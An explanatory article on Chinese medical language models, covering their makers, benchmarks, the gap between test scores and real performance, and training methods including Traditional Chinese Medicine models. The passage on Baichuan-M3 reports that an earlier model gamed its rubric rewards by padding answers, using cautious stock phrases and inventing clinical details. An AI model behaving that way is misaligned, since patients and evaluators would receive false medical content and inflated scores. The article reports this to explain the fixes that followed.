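# Chinese medical language models and how reliably they can be evaluated

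## What are Chinese medical language models, and what is meant by a reliability gap?

Chinese medical language models are computer programs that read and write text about health, mostly in Chinese, for patients, doctors and hospital staff. Companies, universities and hospitals in China have released many of them since 2023. Some answer questions from the public on a phone, while others draft medical records, suggest a diagnosis, or write a herbal prescription in the style of Traditional Chinese Medicine (TCM). Developers usually publish test scores with a new model, and many of those scores are high, but it is much less clear how well they hold outside the tests that produced them.

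### The models and their makers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Sha, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A roadmap for medical large language models* that this procedure produces fluent writing but does not guarantee that the content is true or the logic sound. This is a problem in medicine because an answer with the wrong dose can be as fluent as one with the right dose.

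Developers make general models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, for all purposes. A specialised model usually begins as a general one, which developers then train further on medical or TCM material. Much of that training is fine-tuning, which uses examples of the wanted behaviour, such as patients' questions paired with good answers. Developers may add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. People also ask general models medical questions, so medical tests include both kinds.

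Technology companies build the best-known models. Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, released two models from its LingSante family in November 2026, according to *评测成绩亮眼，为何医疗大模型还走不进医院* (林, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai. The smaller has 124 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but can run on a laptop because it uses only 5.5 billion of them at a time. Ant intends the larger, which has 560 billion, for medical institutions. The online pharmacy and clinic JD Health has a model called Jingyi Qianxun, and the AI company Baichuan makes Baichuan-M4.

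University and other research groups tend to publish papers on their models. Fudan University's DISC-MedLLM is an early example. A recent TCM paper, *Lingdan-V2* (2026), presents a specialised model, Lingdan-14B-R1, and compares it with general models and with seven other TCM-oriented and related Chinese systems.

Hospitals mostly commission models. In June 2025 Tencent Cloud won a contract worth 14.8 million yuan to build one for Fudan University's Eye and ENT Hospital. By late November 2026 five such orders above ten million yuan were on the public record, each including almost no hardware, according to 虎嗅网's *医疗大模型频现千万级订单 独立软件服务进入商业化新阶段* (2026). Special-purpose grants paid for most of these orders, and ordinary hospital IT budgets have not yet replaced them. The state also helps develop models. A national pilot base for medical AI, which opened in Guangdong in July 2025, had assembled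 84 specialised models by October 2026, according to 蔡's *国家人工智能应用中试基地（医疗领域）形成84个垂类模型矩阵* (2026).

Nobody seems to keep a reliable count of Chinese medical models. *医疗大模型进入价值兑现期 医院渗透率将达65%* (2026), from the investor news feed 中财网, puts the number at 61 in 2023 and 311 by June 2025. It doesn't define what counts as a separate model, so the figures give an order of magnitude at most.

### The health system the models enter

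China's clinics and hospitals recorded 10.65 billion patient visits in 2025, 510 million more than the year before, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026). More than half, 5.65 billion, were to primary care providers such as village clinics and township and community health centres. But the pressure is on tertiary hospitals, the top grade, which are mostly in cities.

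According to 国家卫生健康委's statistical bulletin, *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025), tertiary hospitals made up 4,111 of the country's 38,710 hospitals in 2024, about one in nine, but took 2.87 billion of the 4.5 billion hospital visits. Their beds were 89.6% full, compared with 53.6% in the lowest grade of hospital. 林 describes people who travel from remote areas to the large hospitals of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and then struggle to get an appointment.

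Online consultation platforms developed alongside this system. Patients typically describe their problem in writing, sometimes adding a photograph or laboratory report, and a doctor replies by message. 虎嗅网's *健康AI入口之战加剧* (2026) reports that Ant bought Haodf, one of the large platforms, in September 2024 for about 200 million US dollars, gaining access to 300,000 registered doctors. The main competitors are JD Health and Ping An Good Doctor. The platforms now offer AI answers alongside human ones, and their archives are also useful to researchers. *MedRealMM* (2026), for instance, tests models on Chinese online consultations from 64 clinical departments and compares their replies with those of the doctors who treated the patients.

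Physicians in China must pass the national medical licensing examination before they can practise. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it the official gateway to the profession in *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations*, and use a pass mark of 60% in their review of models' results. Researchers began testing models on the examination early, largely because it is broad, its questions have agreed answers, and marking takes no judgement.

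Traditional Chinese medicine (TCM) is a separately licensed branch of medicine with its own examinations. At the end of 2024 it had 971,000 licensed and assistant physicians, 19.1% of the national total in the bulletin of the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委), and nearly every community health centre offered TCM services. TCM providers handled 1.85 billion visits in 2025, according to the commission's *2025年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报新闻解读稿* (2026), the official commentary on that year's statistics. A model's high score on questions about Western medicine is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles TCM.

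### How a TCM practitioner reasons

A TCM practitioner collects signs by four diagnostic methods: inspection, chiefly of the complexion and tongue; listening to the voice and breath and smelling any odour; inquiry about symptoms, sleep, appetite and so on; and palpation, above all of the pulse. The practitioner then names a syndrome, the pattern supposed to lie behind the signs, in a step called syndrome differentiation. The practitioner chooses a treatment principle based on the syndrome and a herbal formula based on the principle, then adjusts the herbs and sets a dose for each.

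In a textbook case, a patient is tired, eats little and has loose stools, a pale tongue and a weak pulse. The syndrome is deficiency of spleen *qi* (in TCM, a weakness of the function that turns food into energy), and the treatment principle is to strengthen the spleen and replenish *qi*. The classical formula is the Four Gentlemen Decoction. The modern textbook doses are 9 grams each of ginseng, white atractylodes and poria, and 6 grams of liquorice.

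Two patients with the same Western diagnosis may have different syndromes and be prescribed different herbs, so a mistake about the syndrome can make every later step wrong. Some tests therefore ask for each step separately. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports an evaluation on 60 outpatient cases. Each model had to give the syndrome, the treatment principle, the prescription, its ingredients and their amounts as separate items, along with a Western diagnosis and advice to the patient. A text-only model also needs a person to carry out most of the four diagnostic methods. It can ask questions, but someone else has to feel the pulse and describe it.

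### How many people use them

The largest service for the public is Afu, a health app that Ant launched in June 2025. On 10 September 2026 Zhang Junjie, who heads Ant's health business, told a forum in Shanghai that the app had 150 million users and received nearly 20 million health consultations a day, according to 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿* (2026). These are the company's own figures. Ant was still giving 150 million users in early December, and 钛媒体's *阿福App国际版已在非洲地区上线* makes clear that this is a cumulative total. It therefore includes people who tried the app once and never came back, and doesn't show how many use it regularly.

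The daily figure is the more informative of the two, if it is correct, because it is of the same order of magnitude as the number of visits to all of China's clinics and hospitals, about 29 million a day. The two counts measure different things, since a consultation with Afu may be only one question about a blood test, while a visit involves a clinician.

It also matters who is asking, because many users are probably less able than most people to have a doubtful answer checked. Ant says that 55% of Afu's users live in third-tier or smaller cities, 25% are older people, and 16% of consultations take place in the early hours of the morning, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿福冲上1.5亿用户，健康AI的“国民级”之路是怎么走出来的？* (2026). JD Health reports almost identical shares for its AI doctor, with 55.69% of users in the smaller cities and 16.77% of consultations in the early hours. Many of these people have no specialist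 nearby, and little besides an emergency department is open at that time of night.

### How testers measure a model

Most of what anyone knows about these models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, and the measure is the share of correct choices. Even this score can be too high if the model's training data contained the test items or close copies of them, because the model may be recalling the answers. This problem is called contamination, and old examination papers are an obvious risk because they circulate widely on the internet.

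Free-text answers take more steps to grade. Testers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular case or task. For a patient with chest pain, one criterion might be asking when the pain began, and another might be telling the patient to call an ambulance. Physicians can judge which criteria an answer meets, but their time is expensive, so testers commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers.

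Where the right answer is a set of items, such as the herbs in a prescription, the usual measure is F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall, the share of the right answer that the model gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the physician prescribed ten herbs and the model names eight, four of which are on the physician's list. Precision is 4/8 (0.5), recall is 4/10 (0.4), and F1 is 0.44. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low, so a model that lists every possible herb does little to raise its score.

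Tests also differ in how the model receives the case. In a single-turn test, the model gets the whole case at once and gives one answer. In a multi-turn consultation, it has to draw out the patient's information over several messages. Real patients are hard to recruit, and their consultations can't be repeated exactly, so most testers simulate the patient with a language model or a script.

### The reliability gap

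The reliability gap is the difference between what a model's test scores suggest and what researchers know about its performance in other specialties, settings and tests. Part of the gap may come from areas where the model was tested and did worse, and part from areas where nobody has tested it. Either way, the published score is a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model.

An examination score is a safer guide to competence for human doctors than for models, because doctors have also had years of supervised training. *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine* argues that licensing examinations are designed to identify qualified practitioners, and that their aims and content do not suit the evaluation of an AI system. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark built from TCM licensing examinations, provides some direct evidence that models and people find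 different things hard. Three licensed practitioners answered a subset of its questions. The model that did best on that subset scored 87.34% on the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, slightly above its 86.73% on the subset as a whole. It would therefore be rash to assume that a model which gets the hard questions right can also do what a doctor finds easy.

The gap can appear when a model's performance varies by specialty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) found that no system led in all 13 categories of laboratory medicine. The American medical search tool OpenEvidence came first in five and Baichuan-M4 in four, and three general models shared the rest. Scores for kidney diseases ranged from 0.121 for the weakest system to 0.772 for Baichuan-M4, so an overall ranking would be little help to a kidney clinic.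 In *MedRealMM* (July 2026), however, Claude Opus 4.7 scored fairly evenly, between 51 and 58 in nearly all departments. The treating doctors had their widest lead over the best model in TCM, at 14 points.

A reliability gap can also appear in consultations, where a model that reasons well over a complete case file may still fail to ask for the information that decides the case. *MedRealMM* sorted its cases by stage. In history taking, when the patient's story is still incomplete, the doctors' replies scored roughly 70, while every model scored below 50.

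A model's score can also change from one test to another within a single field. *TCM-5CEval* (2025) has five parts, all on TCM. GPT-5 scored 0.750 on the examination questions and 0.519 on the part about classical literature. Kimi K2, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, led three of the parts, while DeepSeek-R1 led on the classics. Difficulty alone can change a score substantially, and a developer could truthfully quote either the higher or the lower number. On the TCM benchmark that *LingLanMedBench* (2026) introduced, DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.6 overall on the full set and 38.9 on the hard subset when the *Lingdan-V2* team ran it. All three general models have since had successors, and a score for one version is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

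## How are Chinese medical language models built?

Developers usually adapt a general model by pretraining it further on medical text, fine-tuning it on medical questions and conversations and, increasingly, using reinforcement learning. Sha and colleagues describe the first two steps as the typical way to make a medical model in any country, and early examples such as ChatDoctor and MedAlpaca were made this way. Each step uses data from different sources, with different faults.

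### The base model

Pretraining a model from scratch takes trillions of words and a great deal of computing, so few medical developers attempt it. Baichuan did so for its first medical model, which *Baichuan-M1* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from models adapted from existing ones. Within the year, the company switched to adapting an existing model. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its next model, which has 32 billion parameters and starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, a general model made by Alibaba.

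A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later training that makes it answer questions helpfully. Baichuan also tried Qwen3-32B, which was newer but had already had that later training. Training from the older base model was more stable and avoided a loss of performance that Baichuan attributed to Qwen3-32B's earlier training.

### Further pretraining on medical text

A general model is trained on some medical text, but its medical knowledge may be limited or out of date. Developers therefore train it to predict more text, mostly from medical sources. For M2, Baichuan used textbooks, clinical monographs, drug databases, recent treatment guidelines and real medical records with patients' identities removed.

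Baichuan also rewrote passages for clarity before using them and inserted "thinking notes", which spell out the reasoning between a finding and a conclusion. Rewriting can add statements that the source doesn't support, so the company limited the rewrites to what the original contained or strictly implied.

A model trained only on medical text can get worse at other tasks, including the arithmetic needed to calculate doses. Baichuan mixed medical, general and mathematical text in a 2:2:1 ratio. It also penalised the model for moving away from the base model's predictions on the general and mathematical text.

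Each source has weaknesses. Textbooks go out of date, and a corpus may contain an old guideline alongside the one that replaced it. Medical records are closer to practice, but they omit much of what doctors consider. Chen Xiuyuan, a thoracic surgeon at Peking University People's Hospital, told 林 that a doctor who suspects lung cancer from a CT report will not usually say so during the visit, so a program working from the conversation cannot record that suspicion.

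*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's health model, which draws on publications, structured medical knowledge and clinical records, and also looks up documents while it answers. The developer can update these documents without retraining the model, so its answers need not rely on outdated training text.

It is hard to tell how much this step contributes, because Baichuan's published scores on HealthBench, the main test in its reports, are for the finished M2, which also went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

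### Fine-tuning and the models of 2023

The first Chinese medical models, in 2023, were mainly experiments with fine-tuning data. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology took LLaMA, a general model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, and fine-tuned it on a few thousand medical questions and answers. ChatGPT had written these from a Chinese medical knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to information such as their symptoms and drugs. The researchers named the model Huatuo, after a Han dynasty physician, and later renamed it BenTsao. Their method was cheap and needed no patient data, but it also trained the model to imitate any mistakes in ChatGPT's answers.

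HuatuoGPT, despite its name, came from a different group, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which combined answers from ChatGPT with replies by real doctors. ChatGPT's answers were long, orderly and polite, but rarely asked the patient anything. The doctors asked questions and gave definite diagnoses, but their replies were often brief and hurried. The group then used reinforcement learning to favour answers that had the strengths of both.

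Researchers at South China University of Technology focused on training BianQue to ask patients questions. They fine-tuned it on long online consultations, in which a doctor typically asks several questions before giving advice, and used ChatGPT to polish that advice. They were also among the few at the time to measure whether their model asked questions at suitable moments.

Zhongjing, from Zhengzhou University, was an early Chinese model trained in sequence with further pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its fine-tuning data included real conversations between doctors and patients, and people with medical training ranked its answers for the reinforcement learning. Fudan's DISC-MedLLM also used real consultations, but a general model rewrote the doctors' replies to make them fuller and more consistent. This removes typing errors and curt answers, though it also takes the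 training data further from what the doctors wrote.

Most of these groups had GPT-4 or human raters grade the models' answers. This was a reasonable way to check whether the new data produced answers people liked better, but it could not establish whether following the advice would have been good for a patient.

Fine-tuning sets have since become much larger, and other models now generate more of their contents. For M2, Baichuan collected over four million candidate examples and kept two million, about a fifth of them medical. DeepSeek-R1, a general model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, supplied most of the worked reasoning. When a question had a known answer, Baichuan discarded responses that got it wrong. This filter may keep correct answers reached through poor reasoning, and it doesn't work for questions without a known answer.

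Public medical datasets consist largely of examination questions, so Baichuan added examples of everyday hospital tasks such as triage and record writing. It also generated consultations by using one program to simulate the doctor and another to simulate the patient. These generated consultations are plentiful and raise no privacy problem, but they include only the kinds of patient that the program can simulate.

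### Rewards for answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so the model can find approaches that were not in the fine-tuning examples. The main difficulty is scoring those answers.

The simplest solution is to use questions with one correct answer. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its developers assembled medical problems with checkable answers and a verifier, a program that checks the model's answers. They first trained the model on examples of complex reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with the verifier's results as the reward. They report that reasoning at length improved medical problem-solving and that reinforcement learning improved it further. The largest version, which *HealMed* (2026) dates to 28 December 2024, has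 about 73 billion parameters.

M2's reinforcement learning also began with questions whose answers could be checked, in mathematics and programming as well as medicine. Baichuan kept questions that required reasoning and were neither too easy nor too hard for the model at the time. After this stage, scores on medical reasoning tests were noticeably higher, while the score on a mathematics test was unchanged. The model improved clearly at diagnosing complex cases and planning their treatment, but less on questions of medical knowledge. Baichuan had expected this difference because the stage was meant to train reasoning, not add facts.

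Most questions patients ask have no single correct answer. A parent who writes in about a child's fever, for example, needs follow-up questions, advice and a clear warning about when to go to hospital.

### The simulated patient

To train for conversations like that, Baichuan built simulated patients. Each one follows a script made from a real case with the identifying details removed. The script includes the main complaint, the history of the illness and past diseases, along with a social background and a personality based on the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. An extrovert asks about treatments unprompted, and a patient who is short of money resists expensive ones. The personality types serve mainly to produce variety, though they are a doubtful guide to real people.

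A large model plays a patient convincingly but costs too much to run for the huge number of conversations that training requires. Smaller models gave information the doctor had not asked for, contradicted the script, or ended the conversation at the wrong moment. Baichuan therefore divided the work among three parts. One writes the patient's replies in character, another checks them against the script, and a third determines when the conversation is over.

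The checking matters because a model can't learn to take a history from a simulated patient who volunteers everything. Baichuan compared its simulator with DeepSeek-V3, a large general model. When DeepSeek-V3 had to play a personality, it kept less closely to the facts and disclosed more than it should, while the performance of Baichuan's smaller simulator stayed steady on both measures. This is evidence that the simulated patients follow their scripts, but not that they resemble real patients.

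### What the rubric scores

Baichuan uses rubrics to score the model's replies to these patients. Doctors could not write a rubric for every moment of every conversation, so Baichuan trained another model to do it. Medical experts first chose what to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions, and empathy. They then selected criteria from drafts written by a language model and gave each a weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a reply should not do. The rubric-writing model learned from these examples to produce criteria for new cases.

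Baichuan compared its rubrics with experts' rubrics on 100 cases and found that they agreed 92.7% of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because two criteria counted as agreeing if they assessed the same dimension, even if they required different things, and because another language model, GPT-4.1, judged the agreement.

A model judge then decides whether the reply meets each criterion. Baichuan found that the judge often misapplied the negative criteria, which describe bad behaviour. It tended to assess whether the reply was good rather than whether it matched the description, so the company wrote separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

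Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Baichuan-M3*, give the formula that turns these decisions into a score for M2's successor:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met − sum of all negative weights) / sum of the absolute values of all weights

For example, a reply to a patient with chest pain might be graded on three criteria: telling the patient to call an ambulance (10), asking when the pain began (6), and recommending a drug without asking about allergies (−4). The absolute values add up to 20. A reply that does both good things and avoids the bad one scores (16 + 4)/20, or 1. A reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance but also recommends the drug scores (10 − 4 + 4)/20, or 0.5. A reply that does none of the three still scores 0.2 because it avoids the mistake.

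### How the score changes the model

For each prompt the model writes a group of different replies, and each gets a score. M2's training method, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score. The result is the reply's advantage:

advantage of a reply = its score − average score of the group

If four replies score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.55 and the advantages are 0.45, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the first reply more probable and the other three less probable, especially the last. A cap on each adjustment keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. Over many thousands of prompts, features that score well become more common in the model's replies.

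Baichuan trained M2 on consultations one reply at a time. M2 talked with a simulated patient, the training system cut out a piece of the conversation, and the rubric-writing model produced criteria for the next reply. Short pieces give a quick and fairly clean training signal, but they don't teach the model to plan a whole consultation, which Baichuan named as its next goal.

Rubrics also favor long replies, since a reply that mentions everything will probably meet more criteria. Baichuan added a brevity bonus of 4/√length, so a reply of 400 tokens (words or parts of words) gets 0.2 and one of 1,600 gets 0.1. The bonus applies only when the group of replies is already scoring well, and it excludes the lowest-scoring replies. On a sample of HealthBench conversations, replies became shorter while scores kept rising.

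HealthBench is OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 doctors. On its hard subset in 2025, M2 scored 34.7 and GPT-5 scored 46.2, while no other model had scored above 32. That is a strong result for a model of M2's size. However, HealthBench uses a model to grade replies against weighted criteria, and M2 was trained with this type of grading, which may explain some of its lead over other open models.

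### What Baichuan changed in M3

The M3 team found that M2's method had encouraged reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the job better. The model padded its answers, relied on cautious stock phrases and invented clinical details. The team blamed the rubrics, which depended only on the question and so became predictable.

M3's training therefore adds new criteria along the way. A program searches high-scoring answers for hidden defects and drafts criteria to catch these defects, and human experts review the drafts. A new criterion is used only if many answers violate it, and is dropped once almost none do.

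M3's simulated patients talk less than M2's, whose talkativeness made conversations unstable and hard to reproduce. In three quarters of M3's practice consultations, the conversation starts from the beginning and the patient mostly answers the doctor's questions. In the rest, the model continues a conversation from a point where the patient has just interrupted with a worried question. This makes training more orderly, but real patients are presumably less predictable.

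Baichuan also split the consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making the final diagnosis. Each has its own reward, and only work above a quality threshold goes on to the next stage. Within a conversation, a single bad step now has its own penalty. The training multiplies the score of the whole conversation by a factor below 1 for that step, then compares the result with the group's unpenalised average:

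advantage of a step = (factor × conversation score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a conversation scores 0.8 in a group with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary step has an advantage of 2, while a repeated question, with a factor of 0.1, has an advantage of −5.2. Training therefore encourages the ordinary steps and strongly discourages the repeated question. Under M2's simpler formula, training would have encouraged the repeated question too.

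The largest addition is a fact check. One program breaks an answer into factual claims, and another looks each up in medical guidelines and similar sources, then marks it as supported, refuted or uncertain. To save time, the system reuses earlier verdicts on claims with nearly the same meaning. Baichuan acknowledges that this can treat claims with slightly different doses as equivalent, which is worrying, and it relies on a later filtering step to limit the effect of such errors.

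Simply subtracting points for false claims would invite new tricks. A model could dilute one false claim with many true but trivial ones, or say as little as possible. Baichuan therefore groups claims that repeat each other and gives more weight to the central ones. It also varies the penalty with the quality of the answer:

total reward = rubric score − λ × weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims

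In Baichuan's formula, λ is less than 0.001 for an answer with a rubric score of 0.7, 0.5 at 0.85, and about 0.99 at 0.95. If a fifth of the content is false or uncertain, an answer scoring 0.95 loses about 0.2 points, while one scoring 0.7 loses practically nothing. This is meant to let the model learn to reason before it learns to be accurate, but it also means that errors in mediocre answers are barely penalized.

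Baichuan did test this part separately, by training a version of M3 without the fact check:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without the fact check | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The fact check nearly halved the refuted claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. This is the best evidence in the Baichuan reports that one ingredient worked as intended. But the error rates come from a stricter version of the same checking system, so any type of mistake it tends to miss would go unnoticed in both training and testing. Baichuan reports that M3 had the lowest overall hallucination rate, but that figure counts an uncertain claim as half an error, and GPT-5.2-High had slightly fewer claims that were plainly false.

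The improvement from M2 to M3 is harder to explain. M3 has 235 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as M2, and a larger model would probably have done better even with the old method. Baichuan tested the finished model on its own benchmark, ScanBench, whose 303 cases go through history, tests and diagnosis much as the new consultation training does. M3 scored 74.9 for history taking and GPT-5.2-High scored 62.5, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the step penalties or any other single change. Baichuan has since released M4.

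In the last stages of building M3, Baichuan combined several models into one. It first trained separate models for history taking, health advice and general tasks. A single model then learned from their saved answers, and later from their guidance on its own answers. This process, called distillation, avoids training one model on several conflicting rewards from the start.

### Ant's LingSante models

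Ant built LingSante in a similar way, as far as the company has described it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model* that Ant pretrained the larger model on a mixture that included medical text, then fine-tuned it, used reinforcement learning for particular tasks, and distilled several teacher models into it.

Ant builds its medical models on its own general models, which Baichuan did not do for M2. It built the larger one on Ling-3.1-flash, according to inclusionAI's model card, *LingSante-3.1-flash*. The smaller one, which also accepts images, is based on Ling-3.0-flash-VL, according to inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*. Ant had already made a text-only medical model of about the same size, described in inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*.

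Both new models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks. The larger model uses 25 billion of its 560 billion parameters at a time. This reduces the computing needed for each token, but the machine must still hold all the parameters. The reference setup for the larger model requires eight Nvidia H200 processors, according to Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026). Gu Jinjie, who leads the LingSante project, told 林 that many hospitals had bought ready-made AI machines and left them idle because large models cost so much to run. Ant intends the smaller model to address this problem.

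Ant tested the finished models on many benchmarks, with mixed results. Le Fil IA reports that the larger one scored 65.72 on HealthBench Professional, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but 56.09 on a set of diagnostic cases where Gemini 4 Argon reached 73.40. The only outside score that Faisal found in November 2026 was 23.3% on a test of medical reasoning over long documents. Measuring what the medical training added would require comparing LingSante with the Ling model it came from on the same tests, rather than with other companies' models.

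Ant has published more about a companion model that checks medical answers for risks. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that learned from seven teacher models. One teacher judged whether answers were safe, and the other six specialised in tasks such as checking calculations, reading laboratory reports and finding evidence. In one example of an unsafe answer, a patient's creatine kinase is given as 204.50, which is the value for a different enzyme on the same laboratory report. The correct value is 39.00. An answer also counts as unsafe if missing information leaves a serious doubt.

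Ant compared different training methods and measured how much the specialist teachers contributed. On Ant's own benchmark, the finished model's mean F1 was almost the same with 4 billion parameters (82.3%) as with 9 billion (82.4%), but rose to 87.4% with 27 billion.

The Afu app gives Ant a source of data that most university groups lack. Users can ask a doctor to review an AI answer in 16 medical departments, and 周 (2026), in *从“望闻问切”到开源模型*, reports that Ant uses disagreements between the doctor and the AI in training. More than half of these involved missing information rather than a plain error, so Ant has trained the model to ask further questions before it answers. The cases involve real patients and doctors, which no simulator can match, but they may not be typical because people who ask for a review probably already doubt the answer.

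### Hospitals' own models

Some hospitals develop their own models. Doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital led the development of Med-Go, which retrieves a patient's history during a consultation and makes suggestions in difficult cases, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). The hospital is now building more than 40 agents, programs that use a model to do a specific task, such as reviewing records. One of Med-Go's developers said the purpose was to free doctors from gathering information so they could spend more time with patients.

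Huaxi Hongyi, from West China Hospital in Chengdu, instead combines more than ten general models with over fifty specialised ones. A score for such a system depends on which model handles the task, so replacing one could change the result. The hospital says the component that writes medical documents saved its doctors more than 300,000 hours in 2025, but this figure does not measure whether the records were correct.

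China Daily gives no training method for either system. Hospital records show what happened to patients after the consultation, which is the information companies find hardest to get. But Zhang Qi, an associate dean at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the paper that hospitals are reluctant to share data because of privacy and security concerns. Labelling and storing the data is also expensive, and the lack of common standards makes it hard to combine records from different hospitals.

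## How is Traditional Chinese Medicine put into a language model?

Developers train TCM models in much the same way as other medical models, but they have less text to work with and less agreement on what it means. *ShizhenGPT* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a TCM model that also takes in images and pulse readings, reports that most earlier TCM models learned from under a gigabyte of text. A TCM model has to learn the names of the signs, the syndromes they point to, and the herbs and doses that suit each syndrome, and no single source covers all of this.

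### The written sources

The classics are in Literary Chinese, the written language of premodern China, which is terse and leaves much to context. *Large language models linking traditional Chinese medicine knowledge and clinical practice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one digital collection holds about 5,000 of them. Scanning software often misreads their rare and variant characters, so scholars still have to proofread the results.

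Old units of weight cause trouble too. A *liang* weighed roughly 15 grams in the Han dynasty, when some of the best-known formulas were written, but modern textbooks commonly convert it to 3 grams. A program that converted the old weights literally would give about five times the textbook dose.

Textbooks explain the theory in modern Chinese and usually give one accepted answer. The pharmacopoeia, the state's book of drug standards, lists each herb's properties, uses and dose. Neither shows how a physician treated a particular patient, so developers also use case records. *LingLanMedBench* draws on a collection of more than 13,000 records by over 300 renowned physicians. There are far more ordinary hospital records, but they are harder to obtain.

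*Tuning and clinical application of large language models in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 projects that had adapted a model to TCM by May 2025. Seventeen used clinical cases, 15 used classics or textbooks, and 10 used official standards or pharmacopoeias. Han, Yang and colleagues warn that such texts capture explicit knowledge but miss much of the intuition that apprentices learn from a master.

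### One symptom, several names

Physicians have several ways to write that a patient has a poor appetite, including *nadai* (纳呆, roughly "sluggish intake"), *shiyu buzhen* (食欲不振, "poor appetite") and *nagu buxin* (纳谷不馨, "no relish for food"). Li Wenyou, chair of Dajing, a Nanjing company that makes a clinical TCM system, gave these examples in 杨's *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* (2026), a report for the news agency Xinhua. A system has to treat all three phrases as the same symptom. Otherwise, a search for similar past patients would find only those whose physicians used the same phrase.

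Li and colleagues attribute the lack of a unified naming system to textual errors, regional dialects and habits of usage over thousands of years. A language model can learn by itself that some phrases are equivalent, because they appear in similar contexts, but a database's developers have to map each phrase to a standard term. Mapping can lose information, since a physician may have chosen one phrase over another for a reason.

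Syndromes have the same problem on a larger scale. The records behind *LingLanMedBench* cover 7,595 syndromes, whereas ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current disease classification, has 216 syndrome categories, excluding catch-all ones. Some of the difference is real clinical detail, such as two syndromes in one patient, but some is presumably different names for the same syndrome.

### Further training on TCM text

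The most direct route is to pretrain a general model further on TCM text and then fine-tune it. Lingdan, the 2024 predecessor of Lingdan-14B-R1, began as a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan model. *BianCang* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lingdan's developers trained it on ancient books, textbooks and the pharmacopoeia. They also made fine-tuning sets on ready-made Chinese medicines and on herbal prescriptions for spleen and stomach disorders.

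TCMChat, also from 2024, uses a smaller Baichuan model and covers six kinds of task, according to *Advancing the modernization of traditional Chinese medicine through artificial intelligence* (2026). These include answering questions, reasoning about cases and recommending prescriptions.

BianCang has the best-documented data of the three. Wei and colleagues pretrained Qwen models on textbooks, encyclopedias, the pharmacopoeia and about 69,000 patient records. Like Baichuan, they mixed in general text and mathematics, along with computer code. They speculated that practice in logic might help the models with syndromes.

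They then fine-tuned the models on about 720,000 examples. More than 55,000 of these pair a patient's history and examination findings with a syndrome and a disease, and another 13,409 pair a patient's condition and diagnosis with a treatment plan. The team used templates to turn each record into a question and answer. It also made about 10,400 questions from the pharmacopoeia about, for example, the dose of a herb or what a prescription contains.

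On one test of naming syndromes from patient records, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 30.4% before any TCM training, 46.6% after further pretraining and 78.9% after fine-tuning. An answer counted only if its wording matched the reference exactly, so part of the improvement may come from learning which labels the records use, which is useful but not the same as better diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining more directly by pretraining the smaller version of ShizhenGPT on different amounts of TCM data. On the 2024 TCM physician examination, the model scored 68.8% with no TCM pretraining, 70.2% with a tenth of the data and 76.4% with all of it. This is good evidence that more TCM text helps with examination questions, although we can't tell from it whether the model's prescriptions improve.

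Many groups lack the resources to adjust every parameter of a model. Fifteen of the 23 projects that Han and colleagues reviewed used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The review attributes LoRA's popularity to limited resources rather than to evidence that it works better, because nobody had properly compared the methods on TCM tasks.

### Instructions for a general model

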